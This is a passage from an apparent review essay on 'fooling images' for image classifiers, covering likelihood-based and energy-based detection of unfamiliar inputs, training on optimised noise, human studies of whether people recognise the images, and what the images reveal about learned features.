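Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They measured how much scaling their networks needed by multiplying random noise by a growing $\alpha$ until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median $\alpha$ was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values above the allowed maximum. When they lowered those values to the maximum, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the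 images.

This second step produces images that resemble some of the sparse fooling images. At $\alpha = 8.1$, about 88% of the colour values are at their maximum, with darker values scattered among them. So very simple images can get near-certain labels inside the legal range too. The theorem cannot explain these labels, because pulling the values back into range moves the image off the ray. At most, it describes the extreme case of an effect that starts within the range, where one class's lead over the others keeps growing because there are no training images to limit it.

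### Discounting improbable images

If high confidence arises where training images are absent, a model of $p(x)$ should help detect such cases by assigning those images low likelihood. The first large test, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018), did not support this idea. It trained generative models on one set of images and compared their likelihoods for that set and another. Most of the analysis uses Glow, which can compute an image's likelihood exactly because it converts the image into a list of numbers through reversible steps.

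They report likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value with the model. Lower means more likely. These are averages for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10:

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

The model assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to its own training pictures, although it had not been trained on any house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap of about one bit per value makes a typical house number about $10^{994}$ times as likely under the model as a typical test picture. Two other kinds of generative model had the same fault, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

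Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result largely to contrast. The house numbers have roughly the same average colour as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around it, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 set. Making pictures greyer raised their likelihood, even for pictures from CIFAR-10.

In a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, the point of highest density can be very different from a typical sample. Suppose a model describes each of 3,072 values as an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The all-zero point has the highest density, about $10^{667}$ times that of a typical sample. But samples practically never come near it, because with so many values, some will almost certainly be well above or below 0. Typical samples lie at a distance of about 55 from it, where the density is low but the volume is much larger. A likelihood test would accept the all-zero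 point more readily than any real sample.

This suggests that the 2014 remedy would catch only some kinds of fooling images. Uniformly random static with 256 levels per value averages at least 8 bits per dimension under any model, because no code can compress it. Evolved static is probably similar, so a limit of, say, 5 bits per dimension would reject most images from the direct encoding. The same limit would presumably accept SPOOF's nearly blank canvases, because a single-colour image is about the most likely image there is. Smooth CPPN patterns would probably pass too.

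Also rejecting images that are too likely could exclude smooth real photographs, such as one of an aeroplane against a clear sky, and a search could still aim for the accepted range. For example, if the bits add up roughly in proportion to area, a canvas that is 39% static and otherwise blank would score about 3.46 bits, the same as a CIFAR-10 test picture.

### Generative models in 2025 and 2026

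*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) again finds that Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or on celebrity faces assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to their own training data. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls this the "likelihood paradox" and lists several fixes, including correcting for an image's complexity and testing whether its likelihood is typical. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) uses the gradient of the log-likelihood at several noise levels instead of the likelihood. It separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers better than previous methods.

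There is a more basic objection, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. To decide whether an image is unfamiliar, one needs to compare two probabilities:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)}$$

Unfamiliar inputs can be detected by dividing an input's density under the unfamiliar data by its density under the familiar data, but a generative model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. In a one-dimensional example, familiar data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar data one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Even a perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so a likelihood threshold must accept both or reject both. Yet the density at −2 is about 400 times higher under the familiar distribution than under the unfamiliar one, while at 2 it is about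 seven times higher under the unfamiliar distribution.

The ratio's numerator depends on how the fooling images are made, so a single ratio may not work for all of them. Retraining with a "fooling image" class amounts to estimating the ratio for one kind of fooling image. That fits the 2014 result, in which a retrained AlexNet was harder to fool with new CPPN images but also rejected harmless CPPN images from Picbreeder.

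Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images step by step, produce far better pictures than the models of 2018. Li and colleagues found that a recent one, the Diffusion Transformer, could still fail catastrophically at detecting unfamiliar images when they used its training loss as the score. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) applied a diffusion model to the embeddings from a pretrained encoder instead of to the pixels, and its likelihoods performed on par with the best detectors. They conclude that the fault lies with properties of pixel space rather than with likelihood itself.

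This is encouraging for unfamiliar photographs, but it may not extend to fooling images, because a search can change the embedding. DINOv3's embeddings of dotted white canvases were nearly as similar to the target class as its embeddings of real photographs. A model of the embeddings can reject such a canvas only if the canvas's embedding is unusual in some other way.

### Classifiers built from generative models

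A generative model can also do the classifying. One trains it to estimate $p(x|y)$, the probability of an image given its class, and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x|y')\,p(y')}$$

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a digit classifier on this principle, partly because an earlier defence against adversarial examples still labelled unrecognisable images with high certainty. Their classifier resisted small changes to real digits better than earlier classifiers did, and most of the changes that did fool it made the digit look more like the wrong class.

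That is close to one of the two responses that *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes as acceptable. If someone optimises noise for a class, a robust classifier should either keep its confidence low or reach high confidence only once the noise resembles the class. The three public MNIST classifiers tested in the paper did neither, giving 100% confidence to optimised noise for every digit.

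Bayes' rule alone does not produce the low-confidence response. With equal priors, the formula is a softmax over the log-likelihoods, so it discards their overall level just as an ordinary classifier does. Suppose real images score around −3,000, and three classes give an image log-likelihoods of −5,000, −5,005 and −5,006. The image is very improbable under every class, but the first class still gets 99.1%. With thousands of pixels, differences of five units are tiny, so such a classifier could easily be more confident than a discriminative one. The same holds if the likelihoods come from a diffusion model. To reject the image, a program has to check the likelihoods before the division, which means relying on $p(x)$ again, with the problems that Glow exposed.

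An earlier classifier was also vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though it was generative. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine that misclassified only 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits, and it misclassified 97.5% of the altered ones.

### Energy scores and other detectors

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can use a classifier's own numbers instead of a separate model. The simplest method rejects an image if its highest confidence is too low, and is useless against an image evolved for high confidence. The energy score uses the logits before softmax removes their overall level:

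$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

An image with logits of 6, 1 and 0 has an energy of −6.0, and one with logits of −4, −9 and −10 has an energy of 4.0, although the classifier's confidence is 99.1% for both. Low energy is taken as a sign that an image resembles the training data, so a threshold of 0 would accept the first image and reject the second.

How much this helps against fooling images depends on how the search raised their confidence. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

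$$E(x) = -z_t + \ln p_t$$

for a target class with logit $z_t$ and confidence $p_t$. At 99% confidence the last term is only −0.01, so the energy is almost exactly minus the target's logit. An energy threshold therefore catches images that win because all the other logits are very low. It misses those whose target logit is as high as a photograph's. A simple first check would be to compare the logits of existing fooling images with those of photographs from the same classes.

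The energy score and similar scores do poorly on ordinary unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs. Detectors using energy and other scores based on logits also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar images, averaged over networks, datasets and scores. They did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures. Many CPPN images consist of stripes, so the detectors might well accept those too.

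Li and colleagues attribute this confidence to a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. A photograph of a dog and a ball is familiar but hard to label, so its score looks suspicious. A striped cloth belongs to no class, but may have the feature that separates one class from the rest.

Other detectors measure how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. They fail when the network has not learned features that distinguish new images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random image from the training classes as more familiar than a random dog image, was 0.537, and guessing gives 0.5. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Detection improves only slowly with model size.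 Even with a very large encoder trained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier trained on examples of both could not fully separate ImageNet photographs from pictures of similar but unlisted classes.

### Training on outliers

Another approach is to train the network to be uncertain. Outlier exposure adds a second set of images to the training and penalises the network unless it spreads its probability evenly over the classes:

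$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), \text{uniform})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. This method requires no new output, unlike adding a "fooling image" class.

When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 network, it improved the detection of most kinds of unfamiliar picture, but not of MNIST digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions, such as noisy pictures, because the network had learned to give low confidence to anything unusual.

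Adding a "neither" class has a similar weakness. In another of their experiments, a network learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "neither". It then recognised bottles and cans as "neither", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Images optimised against a detector

Most of these tests use images collected for another purpose, but a fooling image comes from a search that can take the detector into account. Hein and colleagues tested this in 2018 for confidence-based detectors.

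They compared three ways of training. One network trained normally. For another, half of each batch was blurred random noise, which the network had to label with equal probability for every class. The last trained on noise too, but before each training step a gradient search changed every pixel value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible. The network then had to be uncertain about the altered noise. At test time the researchers ran a stronger version of the same search, with 200 steps instead of 40. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

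| Training | Mean confidence, random noise | AUROC, random noise | Mean confidence, optimised noise | AUROC, optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.5% | 0.827 | 100.0% | 0.035 |
| With random noise | 10.0% | 1.000 | 98.5% | 0.032 |
| With optimised noise | 10.0% | 1.000 | 11.2% | 0.999 |

With ten classes, the highest confidence can't be below 10%. The network trained on random noise looked perfect when tested on random noise. On optimised noise it did worse than guessing, because it was more confident about nearly all of those images than about real pictures. The networks trained on SVHN and CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, but on MNIST, training on random noise was enough to prevent it. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar result in 2014. They trained a network to make no errors on random noise, and it still failed when one gradient step changed the noise.

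Training on optimised noise worked much better and didn't reduce accuracy on real pictures. But the protection is narrower than the last row suggests. The test search started from the same kind of noise as the training and could not change any value by more than 0.3. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which are unfamiliar but look natural, the CIFAR-10 network was as confident after this training as before (76.4%).

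In the scaling experiment, three of the four networks trained on optimised noise also resisted a different kind of image, and the fourth did so only partly. That fourth network, for house numbers, still gave more than 95% confidence to 50.2% of the scaled and clipped images. The share was 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and 0% for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

These networks were small, and confidence was the only detector. The large comparison by Li and colleagues in 2025 includes energy and feature distances, but its main benchmarks are photographs and textures. A version of Hein and colleagues' test for those detectors could start from a black canvas and change single values, as SPOOF does, but accept a change only if it raises confidence in the target class without moving the detector's score toward rejection. This may add little difficulty for the energy score, since raising the target's logit while the others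 stay the same both increases confidence and lowers energy. A detector that uses a separate generative model should be harder to satisfy, because a change that improves the classifier's logits need not improve the generative model's likelihood.

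## Whether people can recognise the images

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that their searches can produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but their paper reports no tests on people. Whether people can recognise the images matters because a classifier that labels a picture "baseball" has made less of a mistake if people can see a baseball in it too. Psychologists have since shown the images to well over a thousand people and drawn conflicting conclusions, partly because they asked different questions and counted the answers differently.

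### What "unrecognisable" can mean

The evolved baseball image has criss-crossing red lines on a white background. Whether people recognise it depends on what they have to do.

| Task | Question | Plausible response |
|---|---|---|
| Name it freely | What is this? | "Red lines", or perhaps "a net" |
| Choose from a list | Which of these labels fits best? | "Baseball", if no other label suggests red lines |
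| Guess the machine's answer | Which label did a machine give it? | "Baseball", even from someone who thinks it shows nothing |
| See it once told | Does this look like a baseball? | Yes, the lines resemble stitching |

These responses are hypothetical examples. Someone who names the baseball unprompted will almost certainly pass the other tests, but people who had no idea what the image was may still see the stitching once they are told. The 2014 paper's claim is only about unprompted naming.

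*Fooling Examples* writes a person's judgement of an image $x$ as a function

$$h(x) \in \{1, 2, \dots, k_h\} \cup \{\text{unk}\}$$

where $k_h$ is the number of labels the person can use and "unk" means that the image is unrecognisable. This gives each image one answer. The baseball could get "unk" from someone naming it freely and "baseball" from the same person with a list, so the function should depend on the task as well as the image.

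The CPPN images won an award at the University of Wyoming's student exhibition, but this doesn't correspond to any of these tasks, because a jury can admire an abstract picture's colours and composition without seeing an object in it.

### Zhou and Firestone's experiments

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments, five of them on images from the 2014 study. They recruited 200 people online for each of the five. They excluded anyone who did not finish or whose median response took less than a second.

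In most of the experiments, participants were told that a machine had labelled the images and that its labels were sometimes surprising. They had to guess the machine's label for each image. The wrong options are called foils.

- **Experiment 1** used 48 CPPN images. Participants saw one at a time, with AlexNet's label and a foil drawn at random from the labels of the other 47.
- **Experiment 2** used the same images, but the foil was AlexNet's second choice. For a round golden blob that AlexNet called a bagel, the foil was "pretzel".
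- **Experiment 3a** showed all 48 labels with every image.
- **Experiment 3b** also showed all 48 labels, but asked "What is this?" and did not mention a machine.
- **Experiment 4** used eight directly encoded images, which look like static. All eight stayed on the screen while a label such as "robin" appeared with five photographs of robins, and participants chose the static that matched best.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with AlexNet more often than chance, and for how many images people did so. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data to calculate the average share of images on which a participant agreed with AlexNet (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020). The table gives both sets of results.

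| Experiment | People | People above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: random foil | 185 | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| 2: second-choice foil | 181 | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 3a: 48 labels, guess the machine's | 161 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 3b: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 4: static | 167 | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

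Experiments 3a and 3b had almost identical results, so it made little difference whether people guessed the machine's answer or gave their own. The number and choice of labels mattered much more.

Experiment 4 is the most surprising, because static seems to contain nothing to recognise. Zhou and Firestone note that a small, often central "object" is visible in these images on very close inspection. Participants also improved over the eight trials, which they attribute to practice. Elimination may also have helped, since the same eight images stayed on the screen and participants could ignore any they had already matched confidently.

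The remaining three experiments used adversarial examples: 100 altered handwritten digits, 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 106 images of three-dimensional objects with misleading textures. Between 83% and 89% of people agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. But for the digits, mean agreement was only 16%, compared with the 11.1% expected from guessing.

### What the percentages count

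A figure such as 88% is the share of participants who matched AlexNet's labels more often than chance, not how often people chose those labels. In Experiment 3a, someone who matched AlexNet on two of the 48 images counted as above chance, because guessing gives one match on average. Half of those with exactly one match also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have qualified. None of the 335 people in Experiments 3a and 3b agreed with AlexNet on half or more of the images.

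Firestone reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' reply for the journal, and in the published review file he compares the two measures to ways of judging a diet. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if most of them lose very little. He and Zhou wanted to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable, and counting people was reasonable for that purpose. He also points out that 88% is more impressive if guessing gives 45% rather than the 50% a reader might assume.

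A stricter count supports him. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019) counts a person as above chance only if the 95% confidence interval for their score excludes the guessing rate. In Experiment 1, this raises the threshold from 25 matches out of 48 to 32, which only about 1.5% of people would reach by guessing. On this test, 81.2% of participants and 85.4% of images were above chance. As a group, the CPPN images gave people some information about AlexNet's labels.

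The scores suggest that people identified a few images much more clearly than the rest. If people could rule out half of the wrong labels for every image and then guessed among those left, they would score 75% with two labels, close to the result of Experiment 1, but only about 4% with 48. They actually scored 10% with 48. Even that score may underestimate how well people can recognise the images, since Firestone says participants often answered too quickly to have read the whole list.

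Agreement with AlexNet also varied widely between images. In Experiment 3, Dujmović and colleagues found very high agreement on a few images, such as one labelled "chain-link fence" that looks like a chain-link fence, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48. On average, AlexNet's label was the ninth or tenth most popular of the 48, far better than the rank of 24.5 expected from guessing. However, people's favourite label differed from AlexNet's for three quarters of the images in Experiment 3a and more than three quarters in 3b.

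An image that plainly shows a chain-link fence isn't a fooling image, because AlexNet's label for it is reasonable. But removing all such images would, by definition, leave only unrecognisable ones and hide how often the search produces recognisable ones.

### Changing the labels

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people used superficial features, such as colour, to rule out unsuitable labels. The researchers took ten of the 48 images and offered four labels for each. One group of 100 people saw AlexNet's label with three random alternatives. Another 100 saw it with three labels for objects that shared visible features with the image. For an orange curve that AlexNet called a volcano, these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

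On average, people agreed with AlexNet's label 49.8% of the time with random foils and 28.5% with competitive ones, while guessing gives 25%. The second figure is only slightly above chance, though the difference is statistically significant. AlexNet's confidence in its label was above 99% with all 999 alternatives available.

Firestone objects that the researchers picked the labels that looked best to them and then found that other people agreed. That is a fair description of the experiment, so 28.5% can't be taken as the expected agreement with ordinary foils. But competitive foils would rarely mislead someone looking at a photograph of a volcano. The drop in agreement shows that people did not recognise one particular object in most of these images the way they do in a photograph.

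Experiment 2 in the 2019 study was meant to rule out superficial guessing by asking people to choose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as bagel and pretzel, which have similar colours. Zhou and Firestone took the 61.6% agreement as a sign that people could appreciate "deeper features" of the images. Dujmović and colleagues reply that AlexNet's second choice often has less than 1% confidence and need not be the alternative a person would find most tempting. A label with 0.2% confidence might suit a yellow blob no better than a random label would. Other pairs may therefore not be as good a test as bagel and pretzel.

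### Changing the images

The 48 images were also not a random sample of champions. Zhou and Firestone took them from those displayed in the 2014 paper, so they did not choose easy ones themselves. The evolutionary runs had produced five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues used these to test whether agreement depended on the class or the particular image.

One hundred people first chose which of the five images looked most and least like each of ten classes. Two new groups of 100 then labelled either the most similar or the least similar images, choosing from the classifier's label and three random foils. They chose the classifier's label well above chance for the most similar images and significantly below chance for the least similar ones, although the classifier was equally confident about both sets.

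In an earlier draft, the researchers chose the two sets themselves. They added the poll after reviewers objected, and the result was the same. Firestone says it fits his and Zhou's prediction that a search would produce a mixture of images people can and can't decipher. It does, but it also means that we can't infer much about other penguins from success with one evolved penguin.

Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that if an attack's noise is visible and its images also fool other accurate classifiers, people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class. In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues tested this with 20 images, chosen from 10,000 evolved ones, that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives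 were competitive.

That partly supports the conjecture, which is about resemblance and does not require the target class to be people's first choice. The experiment also understates how recognisable such images are, because the researchers removed any they thought simply depicted the target class.

### Static and handwritten digits

Directly encoded images have been tested less than CPPN images, but two studies have shown them to people. The 2019 study used eight, and Dujmović and colleagues compared ten directly encoded ImageNet images with ten CPPN images and two sets made for a digit classifier. Their 198 participants chose from ten labels each time.

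Mean agreement on the ImageNet images was about 26%, compared with 10% for guessing, and was higher for CPPN images than for static. Agreement on the digit images was close to chance, slightly above it for the CPPN digits but not for the directly encoded ones.

Agreement again varied widely between images. In an earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), it ranged from 5.05% to 58.59% for individual CPPN images and from 2.52% to 53% for directly encoded ImageNet images. So at least one image that looked like static was nearly as easy to label as the best CPPN image. The ten classes shared no obvious features, which should have made the task easier. But Firestone suspects that many people didn't know that a "lesser panda" is a red panda, which may have made it harder.

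Participants in the conference study also rated their confidence, which averaged far below the networks' 99.6% for CPPN images, static and digits alike. Many of the choices that matched the network's label may therefore have been little more than guesses.

In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made their own images that looked like static, starting from random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, was more than 99% confident in a target class. In each trial, participants saw three of these images and five photographs of the target class, and chose the image that matched the photographs. The 200 participants agreed with both networks only at chance level, and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single image.

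Firestone accepts this result and calls the experiment the paper's most interesting contribution. His explanation is that human eyes may be unable to pick out the details the network uses. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight can be the main explanation in general, because the same CPPN search produced both recognisable and unrecognisable images.

Firestone's explanation is plausible for the gradient-made static. Small coordinated changes can add up to a large lead in logits, so the pattern that influenced the network's output may have been too faint to see among the random pixels. Evolved static may contain larger changes, which could explain why people could match some of it. To check this, researchers could subtract the starting pixels from each finished image, raise the contrast of what remains and show that to people.

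### Which findings are compatible

Zhou and Firestone have a good case against the word "totally" in "totally unrecognizable". Although AlexNet alone guided the search, people preferred its label to a random one for 45 of the 48 CPPN images. When people had 48 labels to choose from, they chose AlexNet's about five times as often as chance would predict. According to the published reviews, Nguyen himself told Firestone that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement.

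Dujmović and colleagues make a good case against treating this as the same kind of recognition. AlexNet picked one class out of 1,000 with near certainty, whereas people given 48 labels usually chose a different one. People did barely better than guessing when the alternatives shared the image's colours and shapes. In their reply, Dujmović and colleagues conclude that people and current networks categorise objects in fundamentally different ways. A comparison of labels can't establish that by itself, but the low agreement still needs explaining.

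Most of the measurements are compatible with each other. An image can share features with its target class without showing enough for people to identify the class, and the same search can produce both recognisable and unrecognisable images. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the 2014 paper said only that it was "possible" to produce totally unrecognisable images, so it is not refuted if people recognise some of them.

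Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that participants recognised most of the images quickly and spontaneously. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but does not appear to be one. Researchers still dispute whether the features the images share with real objects are superficial, such as a bagel's colour, or distinguish a bagel from similar things. Experiments with competitive foils suggest that the shared features are superficial for most of the images tested.

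### What people have not been asked

None of these experiments offered "I don't recognise anything" as an answer. Participants had to choose, so even meaningless patterns would have been given a full set of labels. A preliminary study came closest to free naming: 20 people suggested three labels for each of the 20 images that fooled many networks. Dujmović and colleagues used the suggestions to choose foils and did not report how often the suggestions included the networks' label.

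Later work has mostly concerned adversarial examples. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that slight changes to photographs can influence people's judgements as well as a network's. The altered photographs still show their original objects, so we can't infer from this result whether people can find an object in an evolved pattern.

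A literature search found no human study of fooling images from 2025 or 2026, and no test on people of the nearly blank images that Gupta and colleagues made with SPOOF. People might be able to match some of these images to a class, even if most would probably agree with Gupta and colleagues that they are "essentially empty". Static looks empty too, and participants were able to match some of it to a class. A few hundred coloured dots might also provide a clue. For instance, orange and blue dots could lead people to choose "starfish" if the other labels were "piano" and "snowplough".

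A better test would draw champions at random from CPPN, direct and SPOOF searches and ask people to name each one, allowing "don't know" as an answer. The same people could then choose from a list of labels, and then say whether they saw the resemblance once told the network's label. Including photographs would show how well people do when an object is present. For SPOOF, a second set of images with the same colours in random positions would show whether people were using anything besides colour.

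## What the images can reveal about a classifier

Researchers may learn something about a classifier from an evolved image even if nobody can name the object in it. Nguyen and colleagues describe their CPPN search as a new way to visualise the features a network has learned. On this view, if an image of red stitching on white gets 99% confidence for "baseball", stitching is one of the features AlexNet uses to recognise baseballs.

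The inference assumes that the stitching produced the score and that stitching also affects how AlexNet classifies photographs. Two broader conclusions need separate support: that different-looking images of the same class reveal different features, and that a class is hard to fake if the search finds no high-scoring image for it.

### Which parts of an image produce the score

Many of the CPPN images contain something that suits their label, such as the buttons of the remote control or the vertical bars in images labelled 1. A viewer who knows the label can find something fitting in many abstract pictures, so a single resemblance is weaker evidence than the bars, which recurred in dozens of independent runs.

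A more direct method is to remove part of an image and score it again. Nguyen and colleagues used it to test whether the repeated elements common in CPPN images raised AlexNet's confidence or were there only because CPPNs repeat patterns so easily. They removed some of the copies by hand, and confidence fell slightly for many of the images, so the extra copies in those images had been contributing to the score.

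Softmax makes the size of such a drop hard to interpret. Suppose each of the 20 buttons in an image adds 1 to the logit for "remote control", and the other 999 logits are 0.

| Buttons left | Logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 99.9998% |
| 15 | 15 | 99.97% |
| 10 | 10 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 12.9% |

Every button contributes equally, but removing the first five lowers the confidence by only 0.03 percentage points. A small drop can therefore mean either that the copies barely matter or that the image has far more of them than high confidence requires. Comparing logits would show which is true.

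Nguyen and colleagues infer from the ablation that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features, such as a texture or an ear, rather than the global structure of objects. They argue that a network that had learned global structure should give lower scores to images with endless buttons or many pairs of fox ears, which photographs rarely contain.

This goes further than the ablation. AlexNet evidently doesn't penalise extra buttons enough to cancel what they add, but it may still respond to their arrangement. One could test this by shuffling the buttons without removing any. If the logit stayed the same, the arrangement would not matter in that image. Even then, AlexNet might use an object's overall shape to classify a photograph.

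### Whether the same features matter in photographs

An ablation on an evolved image shows only which features matter in that image. AlexNet might recognise most photographed baseballs by the gloves, grass and players around them, and respond strongly to stitching only when the picture contains little else. Some optimised images may also depend on effects that photographs never produce. SPOOK's dotted canvases seem to do so, because blending one with a photograph of its target usually lowers the similarity at first.

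The second assumption therefore needs a test on photographs, which could go as follows:

1. People who have seen only the evolved baseballs write down the features they have in common, such as red stitching on white.
2. The researchers choose 200 photographs of baseballs that AlexNet did not train on and classifies correctly.
3. An editor makes two copies of each photograph, replacing the stitching with plain leather in one and altering an equally large area without stitching in the other.
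4. The researchers run both copies through AlexNet and compare its lead for "baseball" over the strongest rival class.

If $z_b$ is the logit for baseball, the lead and the effect of the stitching are

$$D(x) = z_b(x) - \max_{j \neq b} z_j(x) \qquad E = \text{mean}\left[D(x_{\text{control}}) - D(x_{\text{no stitching}})\right]$$

Suppose the lead averages 5.5 in the control copies and 3.0 in the copies without stitching. The effect of removing the stitching is then 2.5, which cuts the ratio of baseball's probability to its rival's by a factor of about 12. The control copies matter because any edit may lower the score.

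A complementary test would add stitching to photographs of eggs and golf balls. If random red lines raised the baseball logit just as much, the network would be responding to the colour rather than the stitching.

Evolved images should also be compared with ordinary photographs as a source of ideas about which features a classifier uses. Someone who has seen only photographs of baseballs might also suggest stitching. The evolved images are useful if they lead people to features that have larger effects or that people would otherwise miss.

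### Whether different images show different features

Two runs of the CPPN search produced different designs for the same lizard classes. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that AlexNet has learned a variety of features for each class, but the differences could also come from the encoding and from chance. A CPPN can draw the same orange edge as a wave, a ring or a stripe, and random mutations determine which it draws first.

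The classifier's last layer offers a way to check, because a class's logit is a weighted sum of features and researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes. Suppose three starfish images all have a logit of 12, made up as follows:

| Image | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange waves | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Orange rings | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Pale speckles | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The waves and the rings look different but get most of their score from the same feature, while the speckles rely on another. The three designs therefore form only two groups when sorted by which feature contributes most to their score. This grouping is approximate, because one feature in the last layer may respond to several patterns.

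Running other searches for the same class would help separate the network's influence on the images from the encoding's. If CPPNs, the direct encoding and gradient ascent all produce images that activate feature 1, the encoding is unlikely to be why they activate it. If no CPPN image activates feature 2, the network may still use that feature, because CPPNs may be unable to draw the pattern that activates it.

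### When a search finds nothing

A search establishes a lower limit on how high a class can score. If $S$ is the set of images that the program tried, then

$$\max_{x \in S} p_c(x) \leq \max_{\text{all } x} p_c(x)$$

If the search finds an image that scores 99%, the classifier can give a score that high. If the best image it finds scores only 20%, either the classifier never gives a higher score or the search missed the images that would get one.

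A classifier can look hard to fool because the search was too limited. The direct encoding's low scores on AlexNet looked like resistance to static until Gupta and colleagues ran a longer search with a larger population. The type of search also matters. On the same budget, ResNet-50 seemed harder to fool with the direct encoding than with SPOOF.

A claim that a network resists fooling should name the search method, the image encoding and the search budget. The claim is more convincing if several very different searches have failed, especially if one used the network's gradients. A guarantee would require a proof that covers every image with legal pixel values.

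### How often such inputs occur

A successful search also doesn't show how common such images are. Gupta and colleagues infer in the SPOOF paper that fooling solutions are "abundantly present" in noise, because searches find them so easily. That ease is weak evidence, since a program that makes repeated small improvements can reach extremely rare images.

Suppose every colour value in a 224 by 224 image is either 0 or 1, and a program starts from a black image and receives one point for each value of 1. Only one of the roughly $10^{45,313}$ possible images has the highest score. If the program sets one randomly chosen value to 1 at each step, it will find that image after about 1.9 million queries on average, which is roughly as many as one CPPN run on ImageNet makes.

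The control images in the SPOOK experiments suggest that successful arrangements of dots are rare too. Gupta and colleagues found that adding random dots to a white canvas lowered OpenCLIP's mean similarity to the target caption from 0.18 to 0.14.

Neither result is an estimate of how often a classifier in use receives a fooling image, which depends on what people give it. A phone app for identifying plants receives mostly photographs of plants. To estimate the rate, the operator could draw a random sample of real inputs and have people check those with confident labels. If the true rate is $r$, the probability of finding no fooling images among $n$ inputs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about

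$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A sample of 100,000 inputs without a fooling image would thus make a rate above 3 in 100,000 unlikely.

This reasoning holds only if nobody is trying to fool the system. An attacker chooses the input, so they can repeatedly submit images that would never occur by chance.

### The attacks that the 2014 study imagined

Nguyen and colleagues suggest several ways to exploit fooling images. Someone might get past a security system by presenting white noise in place of a face, a fingerprint or a voice, and people nearby might not realise what was happening. A background pattern that visitors ignore might lead an image-based search engine to misjudge a web page's topic. They also mention driverless cars. They did not test any of these attacks.

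To exploit a fooling image, an attacker must find one that works on the target system, either by querying that system or by making the image on a similar network. The image must then still work after any compression, resizing or photography on its way to the classifier.

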